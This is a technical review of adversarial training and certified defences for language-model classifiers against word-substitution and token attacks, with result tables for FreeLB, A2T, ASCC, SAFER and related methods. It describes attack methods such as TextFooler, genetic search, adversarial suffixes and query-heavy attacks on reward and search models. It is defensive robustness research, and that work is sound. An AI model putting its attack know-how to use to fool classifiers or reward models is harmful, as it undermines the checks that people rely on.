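NEFTune improved instruction following by nearly seven points but made mathematics worse, while the other two methods did the reverse. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score but lowered those on MATH and TriviaQA. Staying near the pre-trained model prevented most or all of those losses, as the idea of representational collapse would predict. But staying too close also prevents learning. When Daras and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B to reason step by step, L2-SP scored 37.1% below ordinary fine-tuning on average, while Ambient SFT scored 3.5% above it.

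Altering the words of the training text has slightly raised or lowered accuracy on ordinary text. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a Qwen model trained partly on garbled instructions scored 80.6% on unaltered GSM8K problems, compared with 79.9% after ordinary training. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), training on perturbed data lowered the average share of unaltered programming problems solved from 30.9% to 29.9%, but reduced the relative loss on perturbed problems from 12.8% to 8.2%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that adversarial training can reduce performance on clean data. These experiments used random or ready-made changes, so they don't show whether a gradient search over embeddings would raise a large model's accuracy on ordinary text more than noise does.

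Adversarial search has a clearer role in a related method, sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights rather than the input. *LORENZA* (2025) gives its objective as $\min_{w}\max_{\|\nu\|\le\rho}L(w+\nu)$, where $\nu$ is a shift of the weights $w$ and $\rho$ is its largest permitted size. The method seeks weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined sharpness-aware minimisation with LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. On GLUE with RoBERTa-large, it beat plain LoRA by 1.0% and full fine-tuning by 0.5% on average. It also raised the scores of Qwen-VL-Chat, a larger model that also accepts images, by 1.0% to 1.5% on two tests.

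## Does training on changed words work better than training on changed embeddings?

Training on changed words usually works better against attackers who swap words. Training on changed embeddings tends to do better on unaltered text and runs much faster. The comparison is less clear-cut than this suggests, because methods that change words often assume a lot about the attacker, and the most direct test of embedding shifts used only one radius, which was very small.

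### Adding altered texts to the data

Data augmentation takes the least computation because it alters the training texts only once. If an attack program makes the changes, the defender needs that program or a good guess at it, and the trained model is protected mainly against that attack. Protection also depends on how many versions of a text the attacker can choose from. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested augmentation on small networks that predate BERT. On IMDB, where the median review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions, augmentation raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 35%. On SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence, it raised accuracy from 41% to 71%.

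Training on random synonyms requires only a synonym list, not an attack program. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) draws new synonyms in every epoch, so the training set stays the same size, and replaces words at random again when the model is in use. But random draws rarely produce the most damaging combinations. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested a similar baseline against a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. Under this attack, an LSTM trained on random synonyms kept only 8.1% accuracy on IMDB.

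Back-translation uses a translation model to translate each text into another language and back into English, which usually changes the wording but keeps the meaning. It doesn't require an attack program or a synonym list.

### Generating substitutions during training

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi propose A2T, which attacks the current model before every epoch. It ranks the words of a text by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their embeddings, then replaces them one at a time with close neighbours among word vectors built to keep antonyms apart. It accepts a replacement only if the part of speech stays the same and a small language model rates the two texts as similar.

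The gradient ranking takes one forward and backward pass, whereas TextFooler ranks words by running the model once for each. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 with TextFooler and the gradient ranking, and 5,988 with A2T, which also uses a lighter similarity check. At six seconds per review, A2T is still too slow to run on every batch, so Yoo and Qi attack only enough texts before each epoch to produce new examples equal to 20% of the training set. In their IMDB test, generating more examples did not make the model more robust.

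A2T doesn't need the attacker's program, but its substitute words must come from a source similar to the attacker's. The A2T attack succeeded on 42.9% of IMDB reviews against ordinary BERT and on 12.7% after A2T training. TextFooler, which the model had not trained on, succeeded on 85.0% before the training and 66.0% after it. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

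Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T model on reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary model, and it classified 94% of them correctly. But TextFooler could still fool the A2T model on two thirds of the reviews by finding new alterations.

The choice of substitutes also affects accuracy on normal text. A variant that takes substitutes from BERT's predictions lowered accuracy on unaltered SNLI pairs from 90.3% to 87.9%, while A2T lowered it only to 90.2%. BERT predicts words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning, so some altered texts probably carried the wrong label.

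### Searching the region between synonyms

A third group of methods searches embeddings but lets real words decide how far the search can go. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, take a word and its listed synonyms as corner points and search the smallest convex region that contains them all. Their method, ASCC, writes each point in the region as a weighted average:

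$$\hat v(x_i)=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\hat w_{ik})}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th permitted substitute for word $x_i$ (including $x_i$ itself), and $v$ gives its embedding. Gradient ascent changes the unconstrained values $\hat w_{ij}$. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so the search can't leave the region and needs no projection.

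In the one-token sentiment example, the embedding (1.0, 0.5) has a score of 1.5. Suppose the word has two synonyms, at (0.5, 0.4) and (1.2, 1.1), with scores of 0.6 and 1.3. The lowest score in the triangle between the three words is 0.6, so the prediction stays the same. A ball around the original word needs a radius of 0.63 to include both synonyms, and its lowest score is 0.09. With a ball that large, training also covers changes that an attacker limited to these synonyms could not make, but a smaller ball would leave out at least one synonym.

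Most points in the triangle are mixtures that match no word, so ASCC adds a penalty during the search that favours putting nearly all the weight on one substitute. With a convolutional network on IMDB, this raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. Too strong a penalty makes the search less effective.

Searching between synonyms also changes how the embeddings are trained. In ASCC, the training gradient updates the embedding of every synonym with a non-zero weight, whereas after an ordinary embedding shift it updates only the embedding of the original word. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC model and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for standard word vectors, which means that much of the protection came from the embeddings.

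Zhou and colleagues' method, DNE, starts from random mixtures of synonyms, searches from there by gradient, and trains on every point along the way. At prediction time, it averages the model's predictions on 16 randomly mixed copies of the input, which takes about 16 times as much computation. Training also includes synonyms of synonyms, because if an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", the random copies will mix in synonyms of "fine", some of which are not on the list for "good". Leaving out the synonyms of synonyms lowered accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB by 45 points, from 75.4%. Removing the gradient search lowered it by 34.6 points, and removing the averaging lowered it by 9.4.

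DNE and ASCC both assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, and in their main experiments the attacker and defender use the same list. ASCC also takes ten search steps per batch. The loss of accuracy on unaltered text varies widely. With BERT on SNLI, DNE lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 90.5% to 89.3% and raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6%. Conventional training on substituted words did nearly as well, at 89.4% and 58.2%. With BERT on IMDB, ASCC lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5% and raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

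### A direct comparison

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary BERT with seven other versions on two film-review datasets, IMDB and the shorter MR. Two versions were trained with augmentation but no attack, using either back-translation or SSMBA, which hides words and has a language model fill them in. Three were trained on changed words, using A2T, a variant of A2T with BERT's predictions, or BERT-Attack. The last two were trained on embeddings shifted by three PGD steps, one using labels and the other penalising changes in the prediction. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks (lower is better), accuracy on unaltered reviews, and the time for four epochs on IMDB. The Yelp column shows how models trained on IMDB did on reviews of businesses.

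| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, Yelp | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 79 |
| SSMBA | 61.0 | 60.3 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 113 |
| Back-translation | 41.6 | 56.5 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 211 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 1,601 |
| A2T, BERT's predictions | 49.2 | 57.2 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 1,495 |
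| Embeddings, with labels | 66.2 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 158 |
| Embeddings, label-free | 71.4 | 61.5 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 163 |

All three methods that changed words during training made BERT more robust and slightly less accurate. Embedding shifts with labels made it slightly more accurate on MR, IMDB and Yelp and took a tenth of the time, but they gave almost no protection on MR and made the IMDB model easier to attack. The label-free version also lost more than five points on Yelp when trained on MR, so its gains on new kinds of text were unreliable.

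Altinisik and colleagues conclude that changing words during training protects a model better than augmentation without an attack. Their IMDB results don't support this. Attacks succeeded least often against the model trained with back-translation, which is augmentation without an attack. That model lost almost no accuracy and took about an eighth of A2T's training time. The researchers suggest that a translation model can rewrite long reviews in more varied ways. On MR, back-translation protected about as well as the methods that changed words.

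The results for embedding training apply only to very small shifts, with a radius of 0.003. That is 1/200 of the radius FreeLB used on SST-2 and almost certainly too small to reach another word's embedding. A larger radius might have given more protection but lowered ordinary accuracy. Even with this small radius, embedding training with labels cut the success rate of the A2T attack on MR from 33.8% to 20.9%, while training on A2T itself cut it only to 27.6%. Embedding training was weak mainly against TextFooler and, on IMDB, against PSO, an attack that searches with a swarm of candidate texts.

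Yoo and Qi, who designed A2T, found that it raised IMDB accuracy by half a point and made TextFooler less successful. Altinisik and colleagues, who report using the published settings, found that it lowered accuracy by almost a point and raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 86.5%. It is unclear why these results conflict, so differences of a point in ordinary accuracy between these methods deserve little weight.

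### Do better-focused neurons explain the accuracy gain?

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the better accuracy after embedding training to more specialised neurons. Sentiment isn't tied closely enough to single words for this analysis, so they fine-tuned new models to label parts of speech. For each part of speech, they found the five neurons most closely associated with it, listed the words that activated these neurons most, and counted how many had the right label.

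Across the eight parts of speech reported, the share of words that matched rose from 46% in ordinary BERT to 66% after embedding training with labels. For adjectives it rose from 2 of 15 to 6 of 10, but for past-tense verbs it fell from five of five to none, and for adverbs from 90% to 60%. These counts are small and cover only eight of the treebank's several dozen labels.

A second test, which trained a linear model on only the ten highest-ranked neurons, fits their explanation less well. The linear model scored 34.2% with ordinary BERT, 35.3% after embedding training with labels and 38.6% after the label-free version. The version trained with labels thus gained only about one point, although it had the most focused neurons by the first measure. The analysis shows that embedding training can change how a model represents grammar, but it didn't include the sentiment models, so it can't explain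 why they became more accurate.

### Does adversarial fine-tuning erase what the model knew?

ASCC's large loss of ordinary accuracy may have another explanation. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with the same first author, argues that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget useful features from pre-training. Altered texts differ from the pre-training text, and adversarial training usually takes more epochs, so the weights can move further from their pre-trained values.

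As evidence, Dong and colleagues measured how far BERT's weights moved from their starting values during ASCC training on IMDB. The distance grew throughout training, and it was larger at the end when training put more emphasis on robustness. But weights can move a long way without the model losing a feature, and they call this distance an imperfect measure of how much the model's behaviour changes.

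Their remedy, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model and trains the new model to preserve information from it. Each batch contains $N$ texts with the same label. For each text, the new model computes a vector $\hat s_i$ from the altered version and the frozen model computes $t_i$ from the original. RIFT adds this term to the loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp f(\hat s_i,t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp f(\hat s_i,t_j)},$$

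where $f$ is a learned measure of how well two vectors match. The term is small when $\hat s_i$ matches the frozen vector of its own text much better than those of the others. Minimising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two models' outputs for texts with the same label. Using a single label per batch matters because the classifier has to separate the labels, and a term that spread all texts apart would work against this. With BERT on IMDB, it raised accuracy under the genetic attack by 1.1 points compared with mixed labels.

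The table shows accuracy on IMDB. Values in brackets are standard deviations.

| Training | BERT, genetic attack | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, genetic attack | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 (2.5) | 40.7 (1.1) | 42.1 (2.1) | 45.6 (3.1) |
| ASCC | 74.8 (0.4) | 68.3 (0.3) | 70.3 (1.2) | 63.3 (0.7) |
| RIFT | 77.2 (0.8) | 70.1 (0.5) | 73.5 (0.8) | 66.3 (0.7) |

RIFT added two to three points, more than the spread between runs. On SNLI it added one to two points. Keeping the weights themselves close to their pre-trained values helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy.

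RIFT recovered little of the lost ordinary accuracy. With ASCC, RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 94.9% to 80.1%, and RIFT raised it only to 84.2%. BERT fell from 93.1% to 74.6% and recovered to 78.3%, but another experiment in the paper gives 78.1% for ASCC alone, which would leave almost no recovery. The 78.1% figure is more plausible, since 74.6% is slightly below the same model's accuracy under the genetic attack. If forgetting does occur, either it causes only a small part of the loss or RIFT prevents only a small part of the forgetting.

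Aghajanyan and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, that SMART and random noise preserve more pre-trained information than ordinary fine-tuning. The size of the changes may explain the difference. SMART shifts embeddings only a tiny distance, whereas ASCC trains the model for up to 20 epochs on shifts large enough to reach the embeddings of other words.

### What certified methods guarantee

None of the methods above can rule out a better attack. Certified methods prove, for each text separately, that no permitted combination of substitutions changes the prediction.

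Interval bound propagation can certify that no permitted word substitution will change a model's prediction. For each coordinate of a word's embedding, it takes the smallest and largest values among the permitted substitutes. These ranges form a box, from which it calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. The text is certified if the correct label scores highest even in the worst case. Jia and colleagues trained small networks to keep the worst-case loss low, and reached 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to changed characters as well as synonyms.

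The boxes include points that no substitution produces. In the example with two synonyms, the box runs from 0.5 to 1.2 on the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 1.1 on the second. Its worst corner, (0.5, 1.1), scores −0.1, so the method can't certify the word even though all three versions are safe. Each further layer loosens the bounds in the same way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to certify anything for BERT.

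SAFER, the method of Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, works with any model because it looks only at outputs. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word at random from a set of related words, and takes a vote among the model's predictions. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the copies change only as far as the two words' sets differ. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of word $i$'s set that also belongs to the set of any of its synonyms. Even if the attacker changes all $L$ words, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

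$$q = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{L} q_i.$$

The text is certified if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q$. For three words with overlaps of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, $q$ is about 0.10, so a 65% to 35% vote is enough. For a 268-word review, an overlap of 0.99 for every word would give $q=0.93$, and no lead could be large enough. Long texts therefore need words whose sets match their synonyms' sets exactly. SAFER gets close to this by grouping words connected by chains of synonyms, with up to 100 words in a set.

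With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified that 87.35% of IMDB reviews were classified correctly and that no allowed word substitution could change the prediction. This guarantee is statistical because the vote uses a sample of altered copies of each review, but sampling more copies makes an error less likely. As synonym sets grow, they eventually include words with different meanings. With a convolutional network, sets of up to 1,000 words reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.1% to 67.5%, and certified accuracy from 81.2% to 65.1%.

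Both guarantees hold only for substitutes on a list fixed in advance, and SAFER's list must also be symmetric. Neither guarantee ensures that the listed words preserve the meaning, and Chiang and Lee found that most dictionary synonyms don't fit the sense in which the original word is used. If a listed substitution reverses the meaning of a review that the model had classified correctly, a certified model will keep its prediction and misclassify the changed review.

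RanMASK, which Altinisik and colleagues describe as a relative of SAFER, makes its random copies by masking words instead of swapping in synonyms from a list. Its guarantee therefore holds only when the attacker changes a limited number of words, whatever replaces them.

### Changing the tokens without changing the text

Researchers can also change the tokens a model receives without changing the text, so the meaning stays the same. A tokeniser normally splits a text in one standard way, but the vocabulary allows others. For example, "Revolution" may be a single token, or "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words when the text is split in unusual ways.

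A Llama model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on text split into tokens the standard way, answered 94.0% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy dropped by 29.8 points when the text was split randomly. Fine-tuning on ten randomly split versions of each training question reduced the drop to 11.7 points with one extra split for every ten tokens, and to 0.5 points with one for every two. Accuracy on standard splits stayed about the same, and the model took no longer to run.

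An attacker searching for the most damaging split reduced accuracy to 6.1% after standard fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% after training on splits drawn evenly from all those with a given number of cuts. Training on random splits thus protected against a search far better than training on random synonyms did in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, though the attack still removed about a quarter of the original accuracy.

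Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to how words are split into tokens. With random splits, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model given ten solved examples and no fine-tuning lost 13.6 points on these questions, compared with 2 to 7 points on six general benchmarks. This attack is also possible in fewer settings than word substitution. In an ordinary system the tokeniser splits typed text automatically, so an attacker who wants to choose the split needs a way to submit tokens directly.

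## How much robustness do these methods deliver when tested?

Embedding-space adversarial training makes BERT harder to fool with word substitutions, but usually not by much. With FreeLB or TA-VAT at ordinary settings, an attacker still succeeds on more than half of the texts, and training with much larger perturbations only lowers that share to about half. These numbers depend on how hard the attacker tries and how much information the attacker can get from the model.

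### A controlled comparison on BERT

Until 2021, most papers on defences used their own attacks and attack limits. Li and colleagues trained BERT with eleven defences and ran the same three attacks on each version: TextFooler; TextBugger, which can also misspell words; and BERT-Attack, which takes replacements from BERT's predictions. They applied each attack to 1,000 randomly chosen texts from AG News and 1,000 from IMDB.

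The attacker could consider at most 50 candidates per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news story or 10% in a film review, which is about 21 words in an average review. Li and colleagues chose 50 candidates because a longer list hardly lowered BERT's accuracy further. The altered text also had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the length of the text, or about 2,200 for an average story.

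They also required any defence that needs a synonym list to build its own instead of using the attacker's, and any defence that combines predictions on many copies of a text to average the raw scores instead of counting votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Clean" refers to the whole unaltered test set.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
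|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
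| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB and TA-VAT raised accuracy under attack by 12 to 19 points and slightly improved clean accuracy. Each accuracy under attack was measured on 1,000 texts and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between the two methods could all be due to chance. TA-VAT perturbs each token separately, but this brought no measurable gain in robustness over FreeLB.

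Augmentation beat both of them under TextFooler on news stories but fell well behind on the longer film reviews, and it needs an attack program in advance. It also may not help on every dataset. Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to a set of short film reviews and found no significant change in robustness.

FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, did best in five of the six combinations of dataset and attack, including those with TextBugger. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where accuracy was 41.8% with FreeLB++ and 43.9% with plain FreeLB. That gap is within sampling error, but the changes in FreeLB++ brought no benefit there, whereas on IMDB they nearly doubled accuracy under the same attack. Even where FreeLB++ did well, the model remained easy to fool. TextFooler succeeded on 46% of the AG News stories and 51% of the IMDB reviews it tried.

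### FreeLB++ and the size of the perturbation

FreeLB projects each perturbation back into a ball of fixed radius. FreeLB++ drops the projection and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Since every step has length $\alpha$, the perturbation after $t$ steps still cannot exceed

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha,$$

where $\delta_0$ is the small random start. The number of steps thus takes over the role of the radius. With steps of 0.03, for example, five steps add at most 0.15 and thirty add at most 0.9. Spread evenly over the 44 words of an average news story, 0.9 is still only about 0.14 per word.

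Li and colleagues also varied the radius while keeping the projection. The table gives their results on AG News.

| Radius | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

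Removing the projection gave the same scores as a radius of 1, presumably because the steps never reached that limit. At that radius, PGD and FreeLB do equally well against TextFooler, although FreeLB leads by nearly nine points at a radius of 0.01. The size of the perturbation therefore matters more than the choice between the two methods. Perturbation size also helps explain why Altinisik and colleagues, who used a radius of 0.003, found that embedding shifts gave almost no protection. Against BERT-Attack, however, a larger radius helped PGD but not FreeLB.

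The main comparison may understate plain FreeLB's robustness. Li and colleagues call 0.01 a typical perturbation radius and cite the FreeLB paper for it, but Zhu and colleagues used 0.6 on SST-2. FreeLB scored 31.6% in the main comparison, close to the 30.5% it scored with a radius of 0.01. If Li and colleagues used a radius of about 0.01 throughout, part of FreeLB++'s improvement over FreeLB comes only from returning to the perturbation size that FreeLB's designers had recommended.

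*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 49.9% accuracy for plain FreeLB on AG News under TextFooler attack, nearly as high as FreeLB++. On IMDB it reports 28.9%, almost the same as Li and colleagues' result.

Taking more steps helps only up to a point. Clean accuracy on AG News peaked at five steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without projection, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that after too many steps the shifted embeddings no longer resemble the original text, so the model learns from unrealistic examples. Extra steps also slow training. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that training with FreeLB++ takes 10.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

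### Repeating the test

FreeLB++ performed similarly when Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained it with five random seeds and tested it under the same limits. Average accuracy under TextFooler was 54.7% on AG News and 44.2% on IMDB, within about three points of the original figures. On QNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5% to 45.6% and lost only half a point of clean accuracy.

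In a harder test, the attacker could also see the model's parameters and gradients. Under T-PGD, an attack that uses gradients to search for word changes, FreeLB++ kept 19.6% accuracy on AG News and 15.5% on IMDB, compared with 8.8% and 3.0% for ordinary BERT. InfoBERT did better, with 32.1% and 25.4%. It had trailed FreeLB++ by 19 points on AG News under TextFooler, so a ranking of defences can reverse when the attack changes. Another gradient-based attack, SemAttack, left FreeLB++ with 58.2% on AG News but only 3.4% on IMDB.

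Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested more models and tasks with a less restricted attack. They ran TextFooler on the full test sets instead of samples, using its default settings, which do not limit the share of words it can change. On SST-2, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6% without a defence. Accuracy under attack was 8.6% with FreeLB and 10.7% with TA-VAT.

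Across BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four classification datasets, the average gain under TextFooler was 1.4 points for PGD, 1.8 for FreeLB and 3.4 for TA-VAT. FreeLB did worse than ordinary training in three of the twelve cases. TA-VAT did worse in only one, so its token-level perturbations may help slightly. On SST-2, training RoBERTa with TA-VAT took 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, while FreeLB took 2.6 times as long.

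These small gains are consistent with the results for FreeLB++. Wang and Lin set the radius to 1 but took only five steps of 0.03 from a start of 0.05, so no perturbation could exceed 0.2. Their FreeLB was in effect FreeLB++ with five steps, and they did not test thirty steps. The less restricted attack probably also explains some of the difference, because even a fairly robust model will usually fail when an attacker can rewrite most of a short sentence.

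TextFooler did much less damage on two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the accuracy of undefended RoBERTa from 59.9% to 48.2%, and FreeLB made almost no difference, with 48.7% accuracy under attack. The smaller drop is probably due more to a shorter search than to a more robust model. TextFooler made about 12 queries per question, compared with about 90 per sentence when Wang and Lin attacked a different undefended model on SST-2.

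### Larger models

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied FreeLB to Llama 3 8B, a generative model with about 70 times as many parameters as the smaller BERT. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, using three search steps and radii between 0.15 and 0.6, and attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and random typing errors. In FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim. HotpotQA questions require several steps of reasoning, and Social IQA questions concern everyday social situations. All figures are percentages.

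| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, under attack | No defence, attack success | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, under attack | FreeLB, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.76 | 24.46 | 75.50 | 76.33 | 67.29 | 42.71 |
| HotpotQA | 44.00 | 50.99 | 52.62 | 46.77 | 43.76 | 60.95 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.14 | 48.03 | 63.12 | 74.11 | 22.11 | 77.89 |
| Social IQA | 52.60 | 40.60 | 63.45 | 82.14 | 65.03 | 34.97 |

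FreeLB nearly tripled accuracy under attack on FEVER but more than halved it on CommonsenseQA, to 22.11%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Wang and Lin saw no such drop when they trained RoBERTa with FreeLB for the same test.

Some of these numbers can't be right. Abouzaid and colleagues define attack success as the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. For a model that always answers, this share and the accuracy under attack should add up to 100%. Three of the eight pairs do, but the other five total between 104% and 111%. FreeLB's pair on FEVER totals exactly 110.00%, which looks like one mistyped digit. If the error is in the accuracy, the true figure would be 57.29%. On HotpotQA, the undefended model scored seven points higher under attack than without one, although an attack that starts from the same questions should not help the model.

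FreeLB also raised the clean scores by about 25 points on FEVER and 30 on Social IQA, whereas in earlier work it raised BERT's overall GLUE score by only about one point. Gains this large are another reason for doubt, because they suggest that the two models differed in more than adversarial training. On Social IQA, the higher clean score also explains most of the improvement under attack, since the undefended model kept 77% of its clean accuracy and the FreeLB model kept 79%. On FEVER, the undefended model kept 47% and the FreeLB model 88%, so if the figures are roughly right, FreeLB did make the model more robust on that task.

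FreeLB helped little on questions from fields absent from the training data. Under attack, it scored 34.2% on climate science, compared with 27.0% without a defence, and 45.5% on 80 aerospace questions, compared with 45.0%. Abouzaid and colleagues' own defence scored far higher, but it can refuse to answer, and they computed its accuracy only on the inputs it accepted. One version scored 89.4% on attacked FEVER claims while refusing 81.1% of them, so it answered about 17% of all the attacked claims correctly. Refusing a suspicious input may be the right response, but the score isn't comparable with FreeLB's.

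Training on attacks made of real tokens has produced larger gains in big classifiers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, and adversarially trained most of them. Their attacks add a short string of tokens to a text to change the label the model assigns. In each round of training, they attacked the current model, added 200 attempts, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

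These numbers also depended on the attacker's effort and the form of the attack. Attack success again rose smoothly as the attacker spent more computation. In the settings tested, doubling the computation spent on training did not keep attack success at 2% if the attacker also doubled theirs. Protection carried over to a weaker attack that built its string differently and, in the larger models, to strings placed near the end of the text. No model became reliably robust to strings placed at the beginning. These attacks differ from synonym substitution, so the results don't show how FreeLB would perform at these model sizes.

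### How hard the attacker tries

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* greatly relaxed the limit on queries. It tested models that score texts instead of classifying them, such as search engines and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. The attacker edited an irrelevant passage, or the worse of two answers, until the model scored it above the better one. The attacker could try 256 versions at each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total. That is about 60 times as many as the benchmark of Li and colleagues allows for an average news story.

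With that budget, attacks succeeded between 89% and 100% of the time on models trained with one-step PGD on embeddings. The training mostly raised the number of edits needed. When a language model supplied the replacements, fooling a reward model took 66 steps on average instead of 49, and the success rate fell from 99.3% to 98.0%. For a search model, the number of steps rose only from 34 to 36. Training reward models on gradient-chosen token swaps was more effective against the same kind of swap, cutting the attack success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%. According to the paper, testing with smaller budgets can make models seem more robust than they are.

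A real attacker may not be able to make 131,000 queries, so a limited query budget can be realistic. The smaller number then measures how much work a defence adds for the attacker, but it is a poor measure of how many weaknesses remain.

### Defences that hide the signal

Most attacks that use only the model's output keep the word changes that most lower the correct label's score. If the output hardly changes, the scores can't guide the search, even when a damaging set of word changes exists.

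SAFER and RanMASK both run the model on many randomly altered copies of a text, then combine the results by voting or by averaging the scores. Voting hides some of the effect of a word change from an attacker. Suppose that all 100 copies get the right label, and that one substitution lowers the average score without changing any single prediction. An attacker who sees the average learns that the word is worth changing, but one who sees only the vote count doesn't, because it is still 100 to 0. Li and colleagues tested the same trained models with both voting and averaging on AG News under TextFooler.

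| Method | Averaged scores | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9 | 47.9 |

When the attacker could see averaged scores, masking 5% of the words barely improved on the 19.1% that BERT scored without a defence. With voting instead of averaging, masking seemed to more than triple accuracy under attack. Voting therefore inflates the result, often by more than any training method adds. It does protect a system that reveals only vote counts from this kind of search, but it may not stop an attack designed for such systems. Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores to show that a defence works.

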